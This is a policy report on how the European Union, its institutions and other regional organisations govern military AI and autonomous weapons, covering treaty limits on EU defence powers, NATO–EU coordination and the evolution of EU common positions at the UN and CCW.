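# The role of the European Union in governing the risks and opportunities of AI for international peace and security

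## The European Union's powers over defence and the debate on military AI

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states with a common market, common laws in many fields and a partly common foreign policy. Artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the EU as a matter of international peace and security because armed forces are adopting it and people can use civilian AI for hostile purposes. The EU has no army, and its member governments still make most decisions about defence themselves. The EU can act through diplomacy, regulation of its large market, and funding for research and industry.

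### What counts as military AI

AI is a loose term, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses for any computing technique that lets machines solve problems that once only human thought could solve, such as interpreting images or producing language. AI in the military domain means any use of these techniques by armed forces, and much of it has little to do with weapons. Logistics software predicts when an engine part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. Intelligence analysts use AI to sort more drone footage and satellite images than any staff could watch.

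Decision-support systems come closer to the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, described them in its contribution to the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). These systems combine data such as satellite imagery, sensor readings, social media feeds and mobile phone signals, and give commanders analyses, predictions and recommendations, which may include targets. A person still decides whether to attack.

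An autonomous weapon system is commonly described as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN documents often speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Governments disagree about whether the definition should list all three functions and whether it should include the word "lethal". India, Japan and Singapore want it to require all three functions, because a looser definition might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom argue that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could narrow the talks too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on "lethal". Most other states would drop the word, since new rules might otherwise exclude weapons that only injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disagreements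 to vested interests, because each government has a stake in which systems a future agreement would exclude.

In practice, decision-support software can differ little from an autonomous weapon. If an officer has only seconds to approve each target and cannot check how the software selected it, the officer still formally makes the decision but exercises little judgement. Diplomats therefore use the term "human control and judgement" for the requirement that people accountable for the result decide on the use of force, but how much control is enough remains in dispute.

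### The opportunities and dangers that states name

The Secretary-General's report contains replies from 31 states, including nine EU members but not the United States, and a separate reply from the Union. The advantage of AI that governments stressed most was speed, both in analysing information and in reaching decisions. Several also expected AI to be more precise than humans and make fewer errors. Some therefore argued on humanitarian grounds that AI could help attackers distinguish civilians from combatants, as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires, by giving commanders a better picture of who is near a target. AI could also spare soldiers dangerous work such as clearing unexploded ordnance, and help monitor ceasefires and arms control agreements.

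The ICRC's submission gives the main reason to doubt the argument that AI will protect civilians through greater precision. AI performs best with well-defined goals and representative data, both of which are rare in war. Adversaries deliberately deceive, and training data can quickly lose their value when conditions change. A system that was accurate in trials may therefore be much less accurate in a city its developers had no data on. The Secretary-General's staff summarised governments' hopes and fears without testing them, so greater precision remains an expectation.

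Speed also contributes to one of the gravest dangers on the list, unintended escalation. Military planners describe combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and AI shortens that loop. In a crisis between two armed states, this leaves leaders less time to find out whether an alarming signal was an attack, an accident or a software fault. In its reply to the United Nations, the EU wrote that misperceptions can follow when an AI analysis does not match what a military actually intends, and that AI could contribute to unintended escalation. It added that speed makes it harder to keep human judgement and control over the use of force.

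Governments also fear losing control of AI systems through design flaws, corrupted data or operators who trust the output too much. Several want humans to keep firm control of nuclear weapons. Governments worry too that AI could be misused to launch cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, fabricate videos that sway an election, or help a group make a biological weapon. Much of this misuse requires only civilian technology, which spreads easily, and states noted that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that contain AI.

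### Who decides on defence in the EU

A member state does not need the Union's approval to buy an AI system for its army. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under a more specific protocol, which the governments agreed for Ireland and annexed to the Treaty, each state determines the nature and volume of its defence spending and the nature of its military capabilities.

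The member states' governments set joint positions towards the rest of the world through the Common Foreign and Security Policy (CFSP). Under Articles 24 and 31 of the Treaty on European Union, CFSP decisions require unanimity unless the treaty provides otherwise, and governments cannot use the policy to adopt legislation. The Union can therefore take a position on autonomous weapons through the CFSP, but it cannot use the CFSP to pass a law on them.

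The treaty relaxes the unanimity rule in some cases. A government may abstain and formally declare that it will not apply a decision, while accepting that the decision commits the Union. The decision fails if the states that abstain in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the Union's population. A qualified majority is enough for some matters, such as carrying out a position already agreed, but Article 31(4) excludes decisions with "military or defence implications" from majority voting. A single government can therefore block a decision on how armed forces use AI.

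Once the governments have adopted a position, Article 29 requires them to bring national policy into line with it, but enforcement is weak. The Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, although it can rule against states that break the rules of the common market. The treaty leaves compliance to the Council and the Union's foreign policy chief. A government that departs from the common position risks little more than its partners' disapproval.

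Funding is divided in a similar way. The Union budget normally covers foreign policy spending, but Article 41(2) of the Treaty on European Union excludes the costs of operations with military or defence implications. The member states pay those, as a rule in proportion to their gross national product. The Council can unanimously decide to take other spending off the budget, but the article gives it no similar power to put military operations on it. When the Union sends soldiers abroad under its Common Security and Defence Policy (CSDP), the part of the CFSP that covers civilian and military missions, the member states supply the troops and the equipment, including any AI.

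The bar concerns operations, which leaves the Union considerable room to support the defence industry. The Council of the European Union's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) describes a €115 million scheme, which ministers approved in October 2026, for small and medium-sized firms that develop new defence technology. The Council's larger *European defence industry programme* offers €1.5 billion in grants between 2025 and 2027. The new scheme takes the form of legislation (a regulation), which the foreign policy chapter would not allow. Such schemes are instead based on the Union's powers over industry and research, and Article 40 of the treaty keeps those powers and the CFSP from encroaching on each other.

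NATO, the military alliance to which 23 of the 27 EU member states belong, also limits the Union's role in defence. Article 42 recognises it as the foundation of its members' collective defence, and NATO has its own AI strategy and principles of responsible use. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, describes how European allies assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would comply with the shared principles. Under the second Trump administration, American policy has prioritised fast adoption over many of the concerns behind those principles, so European governments can no longer rely on the alliance to settle how military AI should be governed.

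### What each EU body can do

The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, sets general guidelines, including on defence. The Council of the European Union, a separate body of ministers, turns them into decisions. Defence ministers sit in one of its formations, which met on 28 September 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)*, 2026). Only these two bodies can commit the Union to a foreign policy position on military AI.

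The High Representative, currently Kaja Kallas, chairs the foreign ministers' meetings, proposes policy and speaks for the Union abroad. The office relies on the European External Action Service (EEAS), a diplomatic service with staff from the Commission, the Council secretariat and national foreign ministries. The EEAS drafts and delivers most EU statements on military AI, but it can only take positions that the member states' governments have agreed.

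The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws and runs spending programmes. The AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, exempts systems for exclusively military use, yet the Commission can help pay for such systems through the European Defence Fund, which finances joint research and development. In *The EU and Military AI Governance*, Creutz, Javadi and colleagues (2024) treat the fund as evidence that Europe is an actor in military AI in its own right, despite its very limited formal powers over defence. In October 2025 the Commission made defence one of 11 priority sectors in a strategy for spreading the use of AI. Bruun and colleagues see this as a departure from the Union's habit of keeping military and civilian AI apart. Attal (2026) reported in *Military AI* that on 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, proposed dedicated computing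 capacity for defence and a target of "AI-enabled" armed forces by 2030. The armed forces belong to the member states, which do not have to meet the target.

The European Parliament has less power over foreign and security policy than over legislation such as the AI Act, which cannot pass without its approval. In foreign and security policy, the High Representative must consult the Parliament on the main choices. The Parliament can also question the Council and the High Representative, make recommendations and hold a debate twice a year, but it has no vote on the positions the EU adopts.

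The European Defence Agency is one of two bodies that supply military expertise. It helps governments agree on what equipment they need and develop it together, and each state chooses whether to take part. Its work in 2025 included an EU-wide trial campaign for autonomous systems, according to its annual report, as covered in The Brussels Times' *EU boosts defence cohesion, deploying €858m across procurement, new tech*. The agency also tries to give defence ministries a common vocabulary. Its *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025), which the ministries approved, sets out definitions, a classification of AI systems and a legal analysis of possible uses. The paper is not binding, but shared definitions will make it easier for ministries to write compatible requirements for what they buy.

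In February 2025 the Political and Security Committee, where national ambassadors prepare foreign policy decisions, asked the EEAS for a practical roadmap on AI in foreign and defence policy. *EU 'roadmap' on AI in foreign policy, defense to underpin proactive approach* (Bertuzzi, 2025) lists the roadmap's four themes: threats, military capabilities, global governance, and work with partners such as NATO. The EU Military Committee, which brings together the national chiefs of defence or their representatives, advises on military matters. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the EUMC Working Group meeting* (2025) records that national delegates reviewed and amended the draft military advice on the roadmap on 16 May. Governments then had until 19 May to object in writing. The EEAS presented the roadmap to a Council working party in June, according to a document list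 of the Austrian Parliament.

The resulting document, the European External Action Service's *Military Advice on the Artificial Intelligence Practical Implementation Roadmap* (2025), sets out the officers' advice to the ambassadors, who may accept or reject it. The Committee warned that banning military AI systems too early could stop EU forces from developing defences against Russian or Chinese ones, and asked for a legal, strategic and operational assessment before any restriction. It saw promise in munitions that avoid civilians and heritage sites. It also said that AI can support human judgement in targeting but not replace it, and that a person must validate estimates of collateral damage.

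### Where states discuss military AI

Four forums matter most for the Union's diplomacy:

- In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the talks since 2017 and decides by consensus.
- The UN General Assembly in New York includes every UN member and can pass resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general by majority vote, though they do not bind states.
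- REAIM, the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to draw up voluntary commitments.
- The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a set of voluntary principles that all EU members have signed.

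The UN handles civilian AI separately from military AI. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have mandates for non-military uses only. However, companies sell the same models to civilian and military customers, and the Secretary-General urged states to examine how the distinction between civilian and military AI is blurring. Neither set of talks clearly covers a commercial language model that an army adopts.

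## What regional organisations can contribute and how to judge it

A regional organisation can do five things about military AI: align its members' positions, make binding rules, attach conditions to funding, build confidence between neighbours, and help governments acquire expertise. It can adopt declarations without changing anyone's behaviour, so a fair test of each function is whether governments, armed forces or companies act differently. The tests proposed here are this report's own.

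### Five functions and a test for each

Member states align their positions before a global meeting mostly through committees, where officials negotiate a text and give up the points they care about least. Their delegates then defend the result. Agreement is easier within a region because the same governments meet constantly on many subjects, so one that gives way on autonomous weapons can expect something in return on another subject. The UN's 193 members include rivals with little reason to make such trades, and a small state on its own may have no diplomat who specialises in AI. A common text is weak evidence of agreement, because governments that disagree can usually settle on vague wording. Stronger evidence would be a government changing its vote or national statement at the UN after its region has adopted a position.

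Most regional organisations can only offer their members treaties, which each state may ratify or ignore, and the UN General Assembly cannot legislate. The EU is one of the few regional organisations that can make binding rules. Its regulations apply directly in all 27 member states and are enforced through courts and fines. Market size is the main reason to regulate regionally. A company might leave one small country's market rather than redesign a product, but it is less likely to leave a market of 450 million people. A rule has worked if a regulator or court enforces it, or if a company or ministry changes or withdraws a system because of it. By that standard, a law that exempts armed forces does nothing directly about military AI, even if it works well for civilian products.

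A funder can set conditions that a legislator cannot. It can write a requirement into the grant agreement, such as that an operator must always be able to switch the system off, and check the design before it pays. If several countries finance the same fund, the requirement reaches companies in all of them. A government imposing it alone might worry about putting its own industry at a disadvantage, and the UN has no budget for developing weapons. The test is whether the funder has refused a project or made the applicants change it. If it has refused none, companies may have dropped doubtful ideas before applying, or reviewers may have approved everything. Published review records would help show which happened.

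In confidence-building, armies that might fight each other exchange information about their systems or keep a telephone line open, so that a malfunctioning drone near a border is not mistaken for the start of an attack. Neighbours have the most occasions for such mistakes and know which borders and exercises cause alarm, whereas a global agreement has to suit states whose forces never meet. But confidence-building only works if the potential adversaries take part. EU members do not expect to fight one another, so the EU has to involve states outside it. Success would mean that governments disclose information they used to withhold, or that commanders use the telephone line during an incident.

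Many defence ministries lack the expertise to check a supplier's claims about an AI system. A regional organisation can train their lawyers and engineers and share test facilities. The *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set out technical, legal and political considerations for any state writing a strategy. Neighbouring states can often give each other more specific advice, because they may buy the same equipment or share a language and a legal tradition. The number of workshops held measures only effort, so evaluators should check whether a ministry that had no procedure for testing AI or reviewing its legality adopts one and then uses it to reject or modify a system.

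### What the UN Secretary-General recommended

UN Secretary-General António Guterres singled out confidence-building from the five functions in the conclusions of the 2025 United Nations report on military AI, calling regional and subregional organisations "uniquely equipped to develop and implement transparency and confidence-building measures". He encouraged states to develop such measures at those levels and tailor them to the particular features of AI. This was his own recommendation, not a summary of governments' views, and he gave no example of a regional measure that had already reduced a risk from military AI.

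The governments that replied to him were positive about regional work in more general terms. They valued it for discussions that include more states and fit local conditions, and they listed continued regional dialogue among the priorities for future talks. One suggestion was that any system of governance should take into account that states are at different stages of adopting AI and face different threats, which indirectly supports a regional approach. Regional bodies themselves showed less interest. The report includes replies from only two of them, the EU and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

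### What other regional organisations have adopted

| Organisation | Main text and date | Legal force | Governments concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Principles of responsible use (October 2021); revised AI strategy (July 2024) | Political commitment | All allies, now 32 |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security (1994), not specific to AI | Political commitment | 57 participating states |
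| Council of Europe | Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature September 2024) | Binding on those that ratify, once in force; excludes national defence | 21 signatories, including the EU |
| African Union | Peace and Security Council communiqué (April 2026) | Mostly requests and recommendations on AI | 55 member states |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Defence ministers' joint statement (February 2025) | Political commitment | Ten member states at the time |
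| Latin American and Caribbean states | Belén Communiqué (February 2023) | Political declaration | States at a conference in Costa Rica |
| Caribbean Community (CARICOM) | Declaration on autonomous weapons (September 2023) | Political declaration | CARICOM states |

None of these texts puts a new legal limit on how an army uses AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has come closest to binding law. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the organisation. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence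 and Human Rights, Democracy* entry showed only one ratification, made by the EU on 15 May. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, including three from members.

Even once it is in force, the convention will not cover national defence. The European Commission (2025), in its proposal that the EU join, explained that this exclusion is in line with the Council of Europe's Statute, the organisation's founding treaty. The negotiators therefore had little room to include military AI. They also exempted national security activities, on the understanding that states still respect human rights law when carrying them out.

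The organisation's human rights commissioner, Michael O'Flaherty, has nevertheless called for rules on military AI. He published his appeal, *AI in conflict* (Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, 2026), on 13 November, three days before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. According to a news report in *Európa Tanács* (Ancsy, 2026), he urged them to require meaningful human control over the use of force by law. He also warned that people could use technologies built for war against civilian infrastructure. The commissioner can put pressure on governments, but his recommendations are not binding.

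NATO has the most detailed principles for armed forces. In its 2021 strategy, NATO and its member governments committed to six: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Some have practical content. Reliability means that each system has a well-defined use and is tested for that use throughout its life. Governability means that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. The principles call for "appropriate" interaction between humans and machines but do not require a person to approve each attack. The allies also stated that the principles do not alter existing national or international obligations.

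NATO (2022) set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board as a forum for the allies, to turn the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. The timeline in NATO's overview *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, includes the start of that work but no finished standard. NATO has firmer targets for adoption. In the 2024 strategy, it planned "measurable steps" to bring AI into allied forces through its defence planning process, in which governments accept targets for the forces they will provide. In 2025, allied leaders endorsed a plan under which armed forces should integrate new technology within 24 months at most. A published case of an ally changing a system to satisfy the six principles would be good evidence that they matter, but NATO's overview doesn't include one.

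The OSCE is better placed than NATO to build confidence, because its participating states include Russia and Ukraine as well as the United States. The EU has tried to use it for this purpose. Its *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies* (2025), delivered on 26 February at the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation in Vienna, bases its case on two paragraphs of the 1994 Code of Conduct. One commits states to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of military means, and the other to equip their forces in ways consistent with international law. Both can reasonably apply to AI, although their drafters did not have it in mind. The same statement condemned Russia's war against Ukraine. Agreement on new measures is unlikely for now, because the OSCE decides by consensus and Russia can block them.

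The African Union shows how long it can take to align many governments. Its Peace and Security Council, a committee of 15 member states, first met on AI in June 2024, but the Union still had no common position when ministers returned to the subject on 16 April 2026. The council's *Communiqué* (2026) told the Union's Commission to speed up work on a Common African Position on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. It also called for coordinated African positions in global talks and supported regulation in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". Member states have agreed in the council's founding protocol to carry out its decisions, but these passages set no specific requirements for their armies.

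Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcomed the communiqué as more sober than the council's earlier statements on AI. They wanted it to give more attention to autonomous weapons and algorithmic targeting, because drones have become a preferred weapon in several African conflicts. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, cites the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, a unified position on reform of the UN Security Council, as the most prominent example of African alignment. Africa still has no permanent seat on the Security Council, so a region may agree on a position and still not achieve what it wants.

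ASEAN's defence ministers put more weight on expertise. In the joint statement that ASEAN (2025) published after their meeting in Penang, they committed to the principle that accountability and responsibility can never pass to machines. Most of their other commitments are practical: sharing lessons, training, joint research, and transferring technology on agreed terms, partly through a cybersecurity centre that the ministers already run. The region's defence institutes name disparities in AI between members as a key challenge in a paper hosted by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. However, the ministers set no budget or deadline, which will make progress hard to measure. Malaysia's defence minister announced a further joint statement on AI in defence in October 2025, as reported in The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025).

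Latin American and Caribbean governments have taken the clearest position on autonomous weapons. In the Belén Communiqué they called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and the CARICOM states issued their own declaration seven months later. The defence ministers of the Americas, a wider group, have dealt with military AI more broadly. Argentina told the United Nations that a working group on military AI met at the ministers' 2024 conference in Mendoza to develop international standards. But Argentina's reply to the Secretary-General warned against general or premature regulation that would limit legitimate defensive technology. A regional declaration therefore does not show what each government in the region thinks, and governments' votes at the UN are better evidence of alignment.

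### How NATO and the EU divide the work

Each country in both the EU and NATO has only one set of armed forces, which must meet the demands of both. NATO plans collective defence, so its work on AI concerns the common standards, compatible data and testing methods that allied forces need to fight together. Creutz and colleagues point to standardisation and policy planning as NATO's means of putting AI governance into practice. The EU works through market law and subsidies. It can fine companies, which NATO cannot, but it does not draw up the plans under which most European armies would fight a major war.

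The division is less clear in practice. NATO also supports companies, through DIANA, its accelerator for new defence technology, and a €1 billion venture capital fund. NATO reports that DIANA's network grew to 182 test centres in March 2024. The European Defence Agency, an EU body, also runs trials. A small firm that makes navigation software for drones could therefore seek money and test results from both organisations.

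GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, sees differing priorities as the main source of conflict between the EU and NATO. NATO's first aim is interoperability, the ability of allied forces to work together, while the EU puts more weight on its own industry and on control over critical technologies. The think tank's paper uses the term "unmanaged decoupling" for the danger that the two sets of systems diverge without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a European programme might pay for software that identifies vehicles in drone footage and stores the data on European servers in its own format. If an American command system cannot read that format, officers in a joint operation must pass on the findings by hand, losing the speed that justified the software. Buying the American system instead would avoid the problem but deepen Europe's dependence on US technology.

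NATO and the EU could also disagree over speed. NATO's 2025 plan encourages governments to "accept risk" so that they can buy new technology sooner, but careful legal and technical reviews take time. If the two organisations define reliability or human oversight differently, a company may have to prove the same thing twice, and governments would be tempted to accept whichever approval comes faster.

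The GLOBSEC US Foundation proposes that the EU and NATO adopt "responsibility by design" as a shared baseline while keeping their separate mandates. This presumably means that developers build safeguards in from the start. The idea looks workable in principle, since NATO's six principles contain little that an EU institution would reject. Getting each organisation to accept the other's test results would be harder. American policy is a further difficulty, because NATO decides by consensus and the United States, which now favours fast adoption, can stop the allies from making the principles stricter. The EU does not need American consent to set tougher conditions for projects it finances itself, but doing so could widen the gap between the two organisations.

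### Whether regional initiatives fragment global rules

Governments already complain that too many groups are discussing military AI. Some told the United Nations that initiatives led by particular states, including the REAIM summits and the American-led Political Declaration, were useful but could lead to fragmentation. There was also concern that the outcomes ignored the views of states that had not taken part. The same complaints apply to regional texts. If each region defines human control differently, UN negotiators will first have to reconcile the definitions, and by then governments will be committed to their own. A state that dislikes a strict rule in one forum can point to a looser one elsewhere. Small foreign ministries also have too few specialists to follow every meeting.

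Fragmentation can also occur within a region. Several African Union bodies have started work on AI. Dersso and Habu warn of fragmentation among them and recommend a single framework for all of them.

Supporters of regional work can reply that it prepares common ground, and the texts adopted so far partly support this. ASEAN's ministers took note of the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI and recognised the need for safeguards for human judgement and control over the use of force. The African Union's council endorsed meaningful human control, and NATO's allies committed to clear human responsibility. All three referred to international humanitarian law. These governments differ widely in wealth and alignment, so the overlap gives UN negotiators some language that many states have already accepted. Regional meetings have also fed directly into wider ones. In 2024, the REAIM process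 held consultations in Chile, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Türkiye, and its summit in South Korea endorsed a Blueprint for Action.

Governments agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Some told the Secretary-General that "meaningful human control" is too poorly defined to use, and one view was that it could hamper legitimate research. A region can endorse the phrase without deciding how long an officer must have to examine a target. Creutz and colleagues describe AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution or hierarchy. They expect coalitions to form around different models and compete, rather than gradually converge. The coalition whose vision appealed most to other states would dominate. On that view, a regional text is a bid for influence, and states outside the region may well treat it as one.

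Still, for most of this period there was hardly any global process for regional initiatives to draw governments away from, which weakens the objection. Guterres observed in 2025 that states had considered military AI largely outside the UN. The talks in Geneva covered only autonomous weapons. The UN did hold informal exchanges on military AI more broadly in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, which Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) describes as open to states, civil society and others. Regional organisations now have a place to compare their definitions. They will do the least damage to global rules if they borrow UN wording where it exists, as ASEAN did, and publish their definitions early enough for other states to object.

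## Agreeing a common position among 27 governments

All 27 governments have to accept the wording before a diplomat can speak for the EU on military AI. The result is usually a statement or a working paper, which is quicker to agree than a formal Council decision but carries less legal weight.

### How officials write an EU position

An official in the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, usually writes the first draft, largely from sentences that governments have accepted before. The draft then goes to a Council working party, where each government has a delegate. EEAS officials chair most of the working parties on foreign policy, so the service that writes the draft usually also runs the meeting. Sometimes the chair also delivers the agreed statement. In June 2026, Michał Karczmarz of the EEAS, who chairs the working party on conventional arms exports, delivered the *EU Statement* (2026)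 at a UN expert meeting on small arms in New York.

Delegates rarely vote. Instead, the chair circulates a revised text with a deadline, and the text is agreed if no government objects in time, which diplomats call a silence procedure. A government that objects normally proposes other wording, and the EEAS looks for a version that all can accept. If that fails, the dispute can go to the ambassadors in the Political and Security Committee and then to ministers. Few statements are important enough to take to ministers, so officials have good reason to drop the disputed sentence instead.

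How the EU presents a common position depends on the forum. Only states are parties to the CCW, and the EU attends as an observer. At the September 2026 meeting to prepare the convention's Review Conference, eight EU members spoke before the EU did, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Six of them (Austria, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden) aligned themselves with the EU statement before the EU had delivered it, then added their own remarks. The EU's representative spoke after the states had finished, and the chair cut the speech off when it passed five minutes.

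Candidate countries and other close partners can align themselves with a finished text, but they have no delegate in the working party, so they can only accept or decline it as written. Seven candidates, including Ukraine and Georgia, aligned with the European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) on AI at an informal meeting of Security Council members in April 2025. A month later, nine partners aligned with the European Union's *EU statement* (2025) at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating forum in Geneva. Armenia, Iceland and Norway had joined, but Georgia was not on the list. In November 2025, Georgia was one of eight states that submitted a paper on the CCW together with the EU. Serbia and Türkiye, which are also candidates, appear on none of the three lists.

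This way of working favours existing wording over new wording. It also favours breadth, because a government can add its own concern more easily than it can remove another's. Only one of the ten paragraphs in the November 2025 paper deals with autonomous weapons. The others cover subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons, the International Criminal Court, Ukraine and Gaza.

Working parties meet in private, so outsiders see the final wording but don't learn which government removed what. The procedure also leaves out the European Parliament, and the armed forces can contribute only through their governments or the EU Military Committee.

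### What the governments have agreed

The *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239*, sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, is the fullest account of the shared view on military AI in general. It opens with two positions that the EU calls longstanding. The first is that armed forces must use AI in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. The second is that "human judgement and control over the use of force must always be retained", with people responsible and accountable for what happens.

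The governments described the benefits in more detail. They expected AI to make operations faster, larger and more precise, cut the cost of logistics and maintenance, and let forces operate at a greater distance.

They then named speed as a danger too, because it can lead to misperception and escalation and makes human control harder to keep. If AI is valuable because it works faster than any staff, requiring people to keep exercising judgement will reduce that advantage, and the governments did not say how much speed they would give up. They asked only for international cooperation to study the effects of military AI and possible ways of governing it.

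Austria sent its own reply to the same resolution, and comparing it with the EU's gives an idea of what a joint text leaves out. The EU's reply omits all of the following points. Austria's covers cyberattacks, forged audio and video, and the risk that language models could help someone make a biological weapon. It also mentions the legal duty to review new weapons before using them in war, and that AI could help check compliance with arms control agreements. Austria also suggested that the AI Act's risk-based approach might be useful for military applications.

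The EU covers autonomous weapons in a separate set of texts, because the UN had asked governments to concentrate on other military uses of AI. It described the two-tier approach most fully in its February 2025 statement to the OSCE. Under this approach, states should commit not to develop, produce or use weapons that cannot comply with international law, and they should regulate other systems with autonomous features. The EU introduced the approach as "a path for their possible prohibition and regulation", wording that lets a government agree without promising to prohibit anything.

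The first tier is also a modest commitment, because humanitarian law already forbids an army to use a weapon that cannot comply with it. The commitment would mainly add a promise not to develop or produce such weapons. Some states want a wider ban. Sri Lanka told the September 2026 meeting that a treaty should also prohibit systems that target people directly, a category absent from the EU's wording.

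At the OSCE, the EU wanted a common understanding of the "legal and ethical implications" of military AI. Later that year, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, it referred to "existing legal obligations and ethical implications". This small change suits governments that think current law is sufficient, though it commits nobody to that view.

The EU's language on human control has moved closer to that of the global talks. In February 2025 the governments wrote that people must make decisions on the use of force and exert control over the autonomous weapons they use. In the CCW paper of November 2025, the European Union (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Dutch chair of the expert group in Geneva had put almost the same phrase into the group's draft. The phrase was meant to bring together states that wanted meaningful human control in every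 case and states that thought the right amount of control depended on the situation.

Most states accepted the phrase about human control and judgement, according to Bruun and colleagues, but they disagree about its legal status. Austria argues that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States considers them useful for complying with the law but does not think the law requires them. The EU wrote that people must retain control "in order to ensure compliance with international law", wording that is consistent with both positions.

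The November paper also recalled the EU's support for the two-tier approach, this time without the word "possible". The governments expected the CCW to produce "concrete results by the end of 2026" but did not define those results.

The statements of 2026 added little. The EU delivered its *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026) at the Conference on Disarmament on 11 August, and the passage on AI closely follows the 2025 reply. The main addition is a sentence that calls safeguards, transparency, rigorous testing and robust governance essential. In 2026 the governments listed miscalculation, misperception and unintended escalation as risks but no longer explained how AI could cause them.

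In September the EU welcomed the "set of elements" for a future instrument that the expert group had just adopted, and committed itself to building on them, but it did not ask for negotiations. Neither of the 2026 statements mentions the two-tier approach. For September, the simpler explanation is that the EU endorsed much the same thing by welcoming the new elements, which India described as "built around the two-tier approach", though the omission could also be a retreat.

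The common position on a binding treaty has not changed. The EU did not ask for one in the 2025 reply, the OSCE statement, the CCW paper or either of the two 2026 statements.

### The European Parliament's calls for a ban

The European Parliament has asked for much more. In September 2018 it adopted a resolution, by a large majority, urging the High Representative and the member states to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and to adopt a common position before the CCW met that November. In January 2021 the Parliament again called for a ban in a wider resolution on civil and military AI.

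The governments are free to disregard both resolutions, which the Parliament adopted on its own initiative, outside any legislative procedure. The High Representative must ensure that the Parliament's views are duly considered, but the Council does not have to agree with them.

The Parliament can call for a ban by majority vote, and its members are not responsible for equipping an army. In the Council, a single objecting government can keep the word "ban" out of the text. Both institutions now insist on human control, but only the Parliament has firmly tied it to a prohibition.

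### Counting signatures and votes

A joint EU text represents all 27 member states by definition, so texts that governments sign individually are a better measure of unity.

In August 2025, ten EU members and Norway submitted a working paper on the "human element", meaning the part people must play in the use of autonomous weapons, to the Geneva talks. The ten were Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Bruun and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the view that what human involvement the law requires depends on the context.

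A month later, Brazil read out a statement for 42 states, including 14 EU members. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the draft elements a work in progress but a sufficient basis for the group to fulfil its mandate. The signatories said they were ready to move towards negotiations but did not specify whether the outcome should be legally binding. In November Hungary became the 15th EU member to join, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, an article by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

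| Text | Date | EU members | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU working paper for the CCW | November 2025 | 27 | Human judgement and control; the two-tier approach |
| Working paper on the "human element" | August 2025 | 10 (37%) | Human involvement that depends on context |
| Joint statement read by Brazil | September 2025 | 14 (52%), later 15 (56%) | Moving towards negotiations on an instrument, binding or not |
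| Push for a binding treaty within a year | November 2026 | 3 (11%) among its seven leaders | A legally binding treaty on a short deadline |

The last row comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. The three EU members are Austria, Belgium and Ireland. In all, about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, so other EU members may have backed it without leading the push.

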